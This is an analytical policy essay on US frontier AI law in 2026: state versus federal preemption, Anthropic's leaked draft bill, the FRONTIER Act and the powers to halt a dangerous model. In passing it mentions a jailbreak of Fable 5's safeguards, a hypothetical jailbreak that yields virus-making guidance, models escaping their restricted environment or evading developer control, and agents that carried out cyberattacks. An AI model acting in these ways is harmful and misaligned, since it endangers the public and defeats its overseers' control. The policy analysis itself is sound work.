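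How much this matters depends on the kind of rule. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information, and people in Ohio can read a published safety framework as easily as Californians can. A state order to shut down a model would affect people in other states far more, because it could cut off a service they use every day. This is probably the best argument for the part of Anthropic's draft that would have stopped states from suspending models.

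The economic argument for a single national rule is that complying with many different state laws costs too much. A week before the draft leaked, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal AI law could help consumers and industry only if it was "unifying" and "preemptive". He based this on experience with other digital technologies, where he thinks differing state rules proved costly, confusing and self-defeating.

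Representative Obernolte makes a more moderate version of the case. He wants the FRONTIER Act to give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but he also wants those rules to include independent audits and incident reports. When he published his first draft in June, Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Industry groups opposed that draft, as did labor and civil society groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), so companies that want relief from state law do not necessarily want federal duties in exchange.

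### The case for the states

State legislators had been making their own case against preemption since the moratorium of 2025. That May, Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus set it out in an open letter signed by legislators from Virginia, Connecticut, Colorado, Minnesota and New York, among others. The published version, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), called sweeping preemption a major step backwards.

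The states' record supports their claim that they act faster than Congress. California's frontier law had been in force for nine months when Anthropic last edited its draft, and Congress still had no equivalent. States can also correct their laws quickly. New York passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and had substantially rewritten it by March 2026. California's expert panel took about two months to go from an executive order to a list of stricter proposals, although proposals are much easier to produce than laws.

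Defenders of state authority also argue that states can test ideas before the whole country adopts them. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Officials could eventually compare the reports from both states to see whether the shorter deadline produces earlier warnings or only more rushed reports.

Frontier AI is poorly suited to state-by-state policy experiments. When one state raises its minimum wage, economists can compare its employers with those across the border. But the same few frontier developers operate in every state, so once Illinois requires audits, almost no large American developer will remain unaudited for comparison. States can still learn whether a rule is workable and what information it produces, but they will have trouble proving that it made models safer.

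Many defenders of state authority are Republicans. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the revival of preemption in late 2025, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had helped lead the effort to remove the moratorium, suggested that industry lobbying had brought the idea back. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress that autumn came from both parties.

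MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct political pressure from the White House on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. In March 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported growing tension between the White House and Republican state lawmakers who wanted to pass AI bills.

But these defenders do not all want the same thing. DeSantis and Sanders stressed the states' role in protecting consumers while there were no federal rules. Someone who holds that view could accept preemption once Congress passed a serious law, which was roughly Anthropic's position in June 2026. The organizations that wrote to Congress that month through Demand Progress wanted states to be able to exceed even a strong federal law. Polls and letters that count everyone as "against preemption" tend to make this difference hard to see.

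Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is often associated with the states' side. He and Obernolte led a bipartisan House task force on AI in 2024, and by June 2026 he was on the panel choosing AI policies for a possible Democratic majority, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Roll Call found House Democrats split between those willing to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

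### What differing laws cost

Neither side appears to have published an estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The best-known figure in arguments of this kind comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost businesses outside the states that passed them between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, with small firms bearing about a fifth of the total.

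That estimate has little bearing on frontier AI, because privacy laws can reach any business that keeps customer records, while the heavy duties in the state frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, praised that bill for focusing on a "handful of companies", and the state laws focus on much the same companies.

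If a developer just above the revenue line hired ten people at $300,000 each to write safety frameworks, file reports and deal with auditors, they would cost $3 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of its revenue. For Google, the cost would be negligible. A long delay to a new model could cost much more, but none of the three laws requires state approval before a model is released.

The worry about small firms is more reasonable for other kinds of AI law. A startup with twenty employees that sells a hiring tool or a companion chatbot may have to follow different rules in Illinois, Colorado and California, and it can't spread the cost of a lawyer over billions of dollars in sales. But Anthropic's draft would have left most of those laws in place. It would have mainly helped the companies that needed relief least, so the argument about small firms supports a much broader preemption clause than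 the one Anthropic wrote.

Both sides also cite large counts of state measures that have little to do with frontier safety. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the 781 AI bills it said states had already introduced that year, though most bills never become law. On the other side, the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 existing laws that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Those laws range from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars. The count is a fair measure of what the moratorium threatened, but only three states had enacted laws aimed specifically at frontier safety when Anthropic's draft leaked.

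Those three laws are similar. When laws differ only in how strict they are, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest, so complying with ten costs little more than complying with one.

This stops working when states require separate procedures. If six states each required an evaluation every four months by an evaluator licensed in that state, a developer would need 18 evaluations a year unless the states recognized one another's licenses. Its engineers might give every evaluation team nearly the same briefing and learn little from the later evaluations. The example is plausible because Massachusetts has proposed evaluations every four months and California's panel has proposed licensing auditors, though nobody has proposed a system this wasteful.

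The case for uniformity and the safety advocates' case against preemption are therefore both mostly about laws that states may pass later. Both sides expect states to go well beyond SB 53 if Congress lets them, but they disagree about whether that would be good. If states instead keep copying one another, developers will face little extra cost, and the public will lose less from a federal ceiling set at the level the states have reached.

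### OpenAI's route to uniformity

OpenAI has tried to get consistent rules by encouraging states to copy one another's laws. If enough large states pass nearly identical laws, developers get something close to a national standard without an act of Congress.

OpenAI developed this approach while also asking for federal action. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to align its rules with those elsewhere. He suggested that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. When New York settled on a law close to California's that December, Lehane welcomed the similarity but said he still preferred a single federal standard.

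It is hard to tell how much OpenAI influenced this outcome. Legislators have their own reasons to copy an existing law, because it saves drafting time and they can tell opponents that companies already operate under it. Governor Hochul also had her own objections to New York's first version. But the result weakens the claim that only Congress can produce uniform rules.

The strategy is limited because no state has to go along with it. Massachusetts did not, and Ryan reported that OpenAI warned of confusion as the state's Senate prepared stricter rules. Asking every state to pass the same law also means asking each one not to pass a better law. If legislators agreed, the shared law would work as an informal ceiling, although any state could exceed it with an ordinary vote. A state legislature would have needed Congress's permission to exceed the ceiling in Anthropic's draft.

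The informal arrangement is less secure for a developer, but it doesn't require the developer to accept new federal duties. It at least leaves the decision open for safety advocates, since a state that learned from a bad accident in 2027 could tighten its own law that year.

### The response to the leaked draft

There is no known public response to Anthropic's draft from the White House or from OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, although all four companies would probably have had to follow it. Most of the critics reporters quoted by name came from advocacy groups, research organizations and newsletters.

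No member of Congress appears to have endorsed the draft, offered to introduce it, or condemned it by name. The best-known elected official to criticize it publicly was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. Anthropic did speak to some members of Congress, though. Stanciuc reported four days after the leak that the company had told lawmakers it would rewrite part of the text.

There are plausible reasons for the silence, though all are guesses. Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, and admitting this in late October would have invited awkward questions two weeks before an election. Other developers could benefit from the preemption clause and had little to gain by defending it while Anthropic took the criticism. Or it may only be that few people in Washington thought an unsponsored draft was worth a statement.

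The public response to Amodei's November essay, which asked for much stricter federal rules, provides a little more evidence. Hours after he published it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI released an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. Parekh points out that they named no government role or means of enforcement, whereas Amodei wanted Congress to act. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

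In October, several House Democratic committee leaders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices and asked them to report cases in which AI tools had acted in ways their designers did not intend. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions the letters among the party's plans to scrutinize the industry more closely. Much of the information the Democrats requested is the kind that incident-reporting laws are supposed to provide.

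### Whether a safety law needs preemption to pass

Cimino defended preemption partly as a concession needed to get a bill through Congress. Obernolte and Trahan reasoned similarly in June. Broadband Breakfast described their combination of audits, transparency and a three-year limit on state laws as an attempt to make the trade "politically workable".

Taken literally, the claim that no federal safety law can pass without some preemption is almost trivial, because even a federal minimum standard displaces state laws that conflict with it. Cimino's argument depends on the stronger claim that no bill can pass unless it also stops states from going further. The main proposals before Congress in early December give mixed evidence for that stronger claim.

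| Proposal | Main backers | Effect on stricter state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D), Peters (D) | The July bill blocks them on three subjects | Introduced in July; Trahan summarized an updated version on 19 November |
| Senate talks | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Would override state AI laws | No published text found |
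| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Allows them | Outline published on 19 November |
| Blackburn's framework | Blackburn (R) | Allows them unless they conflict with federal law | Text released early in 2026 |

The Senate talks were potentially the most important because the people running them could bring a bill to a vote. John Thune was the majority leader, Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar was the senior Democrat involved. In September, Stan reported that they were still arguing about who should run safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the subject before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

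The SAFE AI Act is the clearest evidence against Cimino's argument. Its sponsors want mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The White House had been pressing Republicans in Utah and other states not to regulate AI.

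Maloy's support shows that a Republican in Congress can back binding federal rules without demanding a ceiling on state law, but not that enough Republicans would. She is one member of the House, and endorsing an outline is easier than supporting a bill that the president of one's own party opposes. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

Preemption can also lose votes. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a federal privacy bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker, objected that it would not give Californians the same protection as their own law, and the bill never reached the House floor. Anyone who cites digital privacy as a warning about differing state rules should also consider that a preemption clause helped to defeat the national rule.

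Trahan ran into the same problem with her June draft. Besides the letter from more than 200 state legislators, she faced opposition from advocacy groups in her own state, which wrote to her on 17 June, according to AI Brief's *Trahan faces backlash over federal AI regulation draft* (2026). She and Obernolte narrowed the clause five weeks later. A drafter who adds preemption to win Republican votes has to weigh them against the Democratic votes it loses, and more Democratic votes are at stake after the November elections.

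### What the elections changed

From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers. Chuck Schumer, who will probably be majority leader, has named the energy costs of data centers as a priority. Trahan plans to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law making clear that companies can be liable when AI systems cause harm, her deputy chief of staff told Reuters. Maria Cantwell, who attacked the 2025 moratorium and has since released her own framework, is next in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

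A bill that only blocks state laws has almost no chance of passing now. Republicans could not pass one in 2025, when they controlled both chambers, and from January they would need Democratic leaders to schedule the vote. Supporters of preemption can still get some of what they want, but will have to offer federal safety rules in return.

Democrats still can't pass those rules alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so some Republicans would have to agree. The president must also sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate) votes to override his veto. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. On 6 November, three days after the election, he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but gave no details.

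Trump's position makes Cimino's argument less certain. If Trump would sign a law with real safety duties in exchange for a ceiling on state law, preemption could greatly help the people who want those duties. If he would veto any mandatory rules, a ceiling wouldn't win his signature, and the sponsors would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. His public statements don't settle which is true. His administration has shown signs of movement, however. Bullock says it spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI before its attitude shifted markedly in the spring of 2026.

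Two other routes would depend less on the president's views. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense bill, so Trump would have to reject the whole bill to stop them. A serious accident could also bring in enough Republicans to override a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build that kind of support, and that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". In either case, the sponsors might not need to offer a ceiling.

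The claim is believable as a prediction about an ordinary bill that needs Trump's signature, but unproven as a general rule. It also supports only part of what Anthropic wrote. Obernolte and Franklin, both Republicans, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which does not ban states from suspending dangerous models. If they could accept a bill without that ban, Anthropic did not need to add one to attract Republicans like them.

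Delay also favors the states. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave differing state laws in place, though a federal standard could also result. If negotiations in the new Congress fail, states keep their laws and can pass stricter ones, so defenders of state authority have less reason to accept a weak bargain. Those who want federal testing or a federal power to stop a model have more to lose from a stalemate, because no state can create a national regulator.

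## Whether the draft would have made a dangerous model harder to stop

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would have stopped states from suspending a dangerous model, and it also set up a demanding federal procedure for suspending one. Critics said the combination could leave the public less protected than if Congress did nothing. Hashim wrote that the draft "arguably" made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release, and Calvin thought it "likely" made a court order harder to get. They had reason to hedge, because the draft's effect depends on which powers officials already had and how many of them it would have preserved.

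### Stopping a model under existing law

In October 2026, officials had no statute designed for halting a dangerous AI model, so an official who wanted to halt one had to use a law written for another purpose.

A state attorney general could ask a state judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. If a company advertised that its model would never help anyone build a weapon, and the model did, the attorney general could sue over the false claim. But the judge might order the company only to change its advertising, since that would end the deception.

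Public nuisance law fits the danger better. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety, and courts can order those responsible to stop. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court let the city of San Jose use the doctrine to bar members of a street gang from gathering in one neighborhood. States have had mixed results using it against companies that sell products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. A suit to suspend an AI model over a disaster that had not yet happened would have been untested in any state.

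The state frontier laws added little power to stop a dangerous model. SB 53 relies on fines, and New York's coming ban on operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement would not stop a reckless developer that kept its statement up to date. The emergency shutdown power that California's expert panel recommended in November is still a proposal.

Federal officials had a stronger tool in export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The department used it against Anthropic in June 2026.

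### The Fable 5 directive

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, although the letter did not demand a general shutdown.

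The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The company had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government had given Anthropic its evidence only orally. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers regained access the next day. The models were therefore offline for about 19 days.

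The government did not publish the order or name the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the order was most likely based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. A company challenging the order would have had few arguments, because the act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies.

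The directive did not need a judge's approval, and Anthropic had shut both models down by the next day. But export-control law is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model because it concerns foreigners' access. The directive led to a full shutdown presumably because Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that had verified its users' citizenship could have kept its American customers, and export-control law would largely not have covered a dangerous model that only American engineers used inside the company.

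By October the administration had also drawn up an AI framework but had not released it. Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Anyone comparing Anthropic's draft with existing law therefore has to rely partly on arrangements that the public cannot read.

### From the evaluator's report to the judge

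The draft would have given the federal government an explicit power to stop a model. The government's main source of warnings would have been independent evaluators paid by developers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Politico report, an evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who noticed the danger in the second week of a six-week assessment could therefore apparently have waited a month to report it.

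Commerce could then have asked for a blocking order, a court order that stops the release or use of a model. Only the US District Court for the District of Columbia could have granted one. Hashim explains that Commerce would have had to make a detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from anything the evaluator had said.

Cimino described the aim as letting Commerce go to court "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". He may have meant that an alarming assessment would strengthen Commerce's case, or that Commerce could not go to court without one. If an alarming assessment was required, a single evaluator's mistaken all-clear would have kept Commerce out of court, even if a whistleblower inside the company had sent the department proof of the danger.

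A judge could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

A blocking order would have lasted 45 days at first, according to Rijo. It is unclear from published accounts what Commerce would have had to prove to extend it. Regular assessments were to take place every 180 days, so a first order would have expired long before the next assessment unless the developer commissioned an extra one to get its model unblocked.

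### Thresholds with a new purpose

Cimino defended the casualty and damage figures by pointing out that Anthropic had taken them from California law. California's SB 53 does use the same figures, but to define the disasters that developers must plan for and write about. A threshold of 50 casualties does little harm there, because a company that guards against an accident that kills 60 people will mostly be guarding against one that kills 40. Anthropic's draft instead used the figure to limit when the government could act. If a model was certain to kill 40 people within a week and injure nobody else, the judge could not have issued a blocking order unless it would also cause more than $1 billion in damage.

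The draft also required an imminent risk, whereas SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material one. A model that could help a terrorist group make a pathogen over the next two years creates a material risk today, but Commerce might have struggled to call it imminent. SB 53 also covers all weapons of mass destruction, while reports of the draft mention only biological ones. If those reports are complete, a model that taught people to make nerve gas would not have qualified unless it had also escaped control or taken part in a cyberattack.

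The draft also leaves unclear how probable the disaster had to be. Suppose evaluators estimate a 1 percent chance that a model will cause 10,000 deaths this month. That averages out to 100 deaths, twice the threshold, but there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether this is an imminent risk of mass casualties or a remote possibility.

Mowshowitz quotes Cimino as accepting that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Lower thresholds would have helped with smaller disasters but would not have settled what counts as imminent or how likely the harm had to be.

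### What the judge had to weigh

The draft required the judge to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. This is close to what courts already do when an agency asks for an injunction, though critics treated it as a serious obstacle. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to apply the ordinary test to the federal labor board's requests for temporary injunctions, rather than defer to the board's view of the case. The draft is much more demanding than the Fable 5 directive, for which Commerce did not have to persuade a judge.

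The instruction on harm is more unusual. According to Hashim, the judge would have had to consider how much an order would hurt the developer, the model's users and the public before issuing it. Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model online. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a judge considers the harm to both sides and the public interest.

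The omission may matter less than it seems, because the judge would have had to find an imminent risk of catastrophe before issuing any order. It could still have changed the outcome of a case near the threshold. If a model earned its developer $50 million a day, a 45-day suspension would cost $2.25 billion in revenue. A judge who weighed that loss against a risk of $1.2 billion in damage from a cyberattack might have refused the order, even though the case met the draft's test.

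### The bar on everyone else

The draft would have prohibited any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model. It would also have barred state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds. A separate clause would have barred states from regulating disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

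The bar would have prevented an attorney general from bringing a public nuisance suit to take a model offline because it might help cause a massacre. Suits over false advertising and claims for damages could have continued. The bar would also have excluded the Department of Homeland Security at a time when some members of Congress wanted to involve it. In July 2026, a bipartisan group introduced a bill that would let the department shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face hack.

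It is harder to tell whether Commerce could have sent another letter like the one about Fable 5. Cimino wrote that the blocking procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". Two facts about the June directive support him. It came from Commerce, the department the draft put in charge, so a bar on other departments would not have applied. It also restricted who could use the models but did not formally suspend them.

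A developer's lawyers could have argued, though, that when Congress writes a detailed procedure for stopping dangerous models, with a judge and a high threshold, it does not expect the same department to get the same result by sending a letter. One sentence in the draft preserving export-control powers would defeat that argument, but Cimino did not quote such a sentence, and accounts of the draft do not mention one.

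### One model under both sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator finishes testing a San Francisco company's model on Monday, 1 March 2027, and finds that a new jailbreak gets it to guide a user through making a dangerous virus. The company thinks the evaluator is exaggerating and keeps the model online.

Without Anthropic's draft, the government might never learn of the jailbreak. The state frontier laws do not require the evaluator to tell anyone, and a jailbreak that has hurt nobody is not a reportable incident in California. If an employee contacted both the Commerce Department and California's attorney general on Tuesday, Commerce could send an export-control letter that evening. Biological weapons are clearly within the purpose of the 2018 act, so this letter would have a stronger legal basis than one about software flaws. The attorney general could also ask a California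 judge for an emergency order that week, but would have no precedent to rely on.

If Congress had passed the draft, the evaluator would have had to warn Commerce by Thursday, 4 March, whether or not any employee spoke up. If Commerce had then taken a week to prepare its petition and the judge another week to decide, the model would have gone offline on 18 March, 17 days after the evaluator finished, and the first order would have expired on 2 May.

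Federal judges can often act faster by granting a short temporary order before hearing from the other side, and Cimino said Anthropic wanted the court to move quickly in an emergency. But a judge who must consider the harm to the developer may be reluctant to act before the developer can describe it.

If Cimino is right that export controls would have survived, Commerce could have sent its letter on Thursday night and gone to court afterwards. The draft would then have made the virus-making model easier to stop, because Commerce would have been sure to hear about it. If he is wrong, Commerce would have lost its fastest method, and the model would have stayed online for two more weeks.

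A realistic worry is that the Commerce secretary would not want to act. Bullock noted in July that the secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. If he did not act, California's attorney general could still go to court under existing law, but under the draft nobody could without some other ground for a suit, such as false advertising. Calvin's reading is strongest here, because the draft would have left the decision to start a case to a single department.

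The draft does better if the model is not on sale and only American engineers use it inside the company. An export-control letter would barely affect them, but as far as published accounts show, the draft's procedure also covered internal use, so Commerce could have asked the court to halt that use.

### Orders before or after the argument

Mowshowitz thought the sequence was backwards and wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control, could not be undone. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

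Cimino compared the draft with the way courts handle urgent occupational safety and chemical risks. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, and that even the workplace law allows an emergency order without notice to the employer. The provision he was referring to, section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, lets the secretary of labor ask a federal court to restrain a danger that could be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before normal enforcement could remove it. An order issued without notice lasts at most five days. Unlike the draft, which requires more than 50 casualties, the act has no casualty threshold, so a danger to one worker in an unsafe trench can be enough. Cimino's comparison supports sending such cases to a judge, but it makes the draft's threshold look very high.

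His better argument was that the government could abuse the power to halt a model, which he called "substantial" and wanted courts to guard. A government that punishes a company it dislikes could also invent a safety emergency. Anthropic had recent experience of the kind of abuse it feared. Besides the June directive, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the government had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. According to Faegre Drinker's *National policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments*, a federal judge temporarily blocked the label and the order in March 2026 as probably unlawful.

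Anthropic took a similar position on the Senate bill. It objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power", and its disagreements with the senators put their agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…*, which relayed a Punchbowl report. The draft's short first term for a blocking order fits that objection.

Mowshowitz called the Fable 5 shutdown "terrible" and ad hoc, and wanted a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether the model should be online while the judge decides. A mistaken shutdown would interrupt service for the developer and its customers for some days, but people could die if the government is right about the danger and the model stays online until the ruling.

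Congress addressed this problem in section 303 of the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency normally has to sue to stop pollution that endangers the public, but if a lawsuit would be too slow, it can issue an order that takes effect at once. The order expires after 60 days unless the agency goes to court. An AI law could allow the same kind of order with a much shorter limit, perhaps five days. In its June statement, Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A short emergency order with written reasons and a prompt hearing could meet that description.

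### Powers lost and kept

| Power to stop a model | Under the draft | Use before the leak |
|---|---|---|
| State court order on catastrophic-risk grounds | Lost | No known case |
| State law letting officials suspend a model for catastrophic risk | Lost | No state had passed one |
| State suit on other grounds, such as deception | Kept | No known suspension of a frontier model |
| Commerce export-control directive | Kept, according to Cimino | Once, in June 2026 |
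| Suspension by another federal department | Lost, except for any national security powers that survived | No known case |
| Federal court order at Commerce's request, for catastrophic risk | New | Did not exist |

As far as anyone has reported, no state had ever used the powers that the draft would clearly have removed to stop a frontier model, so the immediate loss would have been smaller than the angriest critics suggested. But states had had only about six months in which they might have wanted such a power, because Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

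Even an untried power can be useful, because a company may agree to pause a model when an attorney general threatens to sue. States were also becoming more willing to use general law against frontier developers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in November, a month after the leak.

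## Whether the federal standard could replace what states would lose

Whether preemption was worth the loss of the states' frontier safety laws depends mostly on the federal rules that would have replaced them. Two other plans show what Congress could have asked for instead. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, has full statutory text. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for frontier AI on 7 October, nine days before Anthropic's draft became public.

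### The FRONTIER Act and the Cantwell framework

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Under the text published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it covers roughly five companies. These companies must also retain a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months on whether their precautions are good enough.

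Under the act's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. None of the three state frontier laws sets a test like this. The test may be easy to pass, though, because a company that expects its model to speed up cancer research could claim benefits large enough to outweigh almost any risk.

The act also covers more incidents than California's SB 53. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. That would include a model escaping its restricted environment without deceiving anyone, which neither California nor New York requires them to report.

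If a model poses a present or impending catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary can suspend it with a written order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The first order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding. Anyone who willfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use another letter like the one about Fable 5 for that purpose.

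Cantwell's plan goes further on standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write enforceable safety standards and update them regularly. It also proposes that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that the model meets those standards. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to clear a model before release.

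Testing would continue after release. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators. Developers would also have to report unsafe recursive self-improvement without human instruction.

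The framework has no legislative text, however, and the aide said enforcement would be worked out in later discussions. Accounts of the framework report no position on state law. Londono called for a "preemptive" federal statute in response to it. The framework shows how much a leading Democrat wanted from a federal standard, but nobody can yet check whether it would work.

| | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act, July text | Cantwell framework |
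|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator licensing | None; evaluators certify themselves | Commerce grants and revokes licenses | Not reported |
| Who pays evaluators | The developer | The developer; an annual auditor's fee may not depend on the result | Not reported |
| Rulemaking power | None over evaluators or what counts as a safe model | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews those for safety frameworks every year | NIST writes standards and updates them |
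| Emergency powers | Commerce asks a federal court for an order | The commerce secretary issues an order; court review comes later | Not reported |
| Scope of preemption | Disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting, and suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, mostly about catastrophic risk | Not reported |
| Expiry date for preemption | None reported | None | Not reported |
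| May states go further? | Not on those subjects | Not on those subjects | Not reported |

### Evaluators who certify themselves

Under Anthropic's draft, developers would have hired and paid their evaluators, and the evaluators would have certified their own qualifications. Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

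This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose one firm charges $4 million to spend eight weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, and another charges $500,000 to spend two weeks reading the developer's own test results. If both reports satisfy the law, a developer that hires the first firm pays more, waits longer and is more likely to receive a finding it has to address. Some developers would pay for the better test anyway, but their competitors could comply for an eighth of the price, and the thorough firm would lose customers until it cut back its tests.

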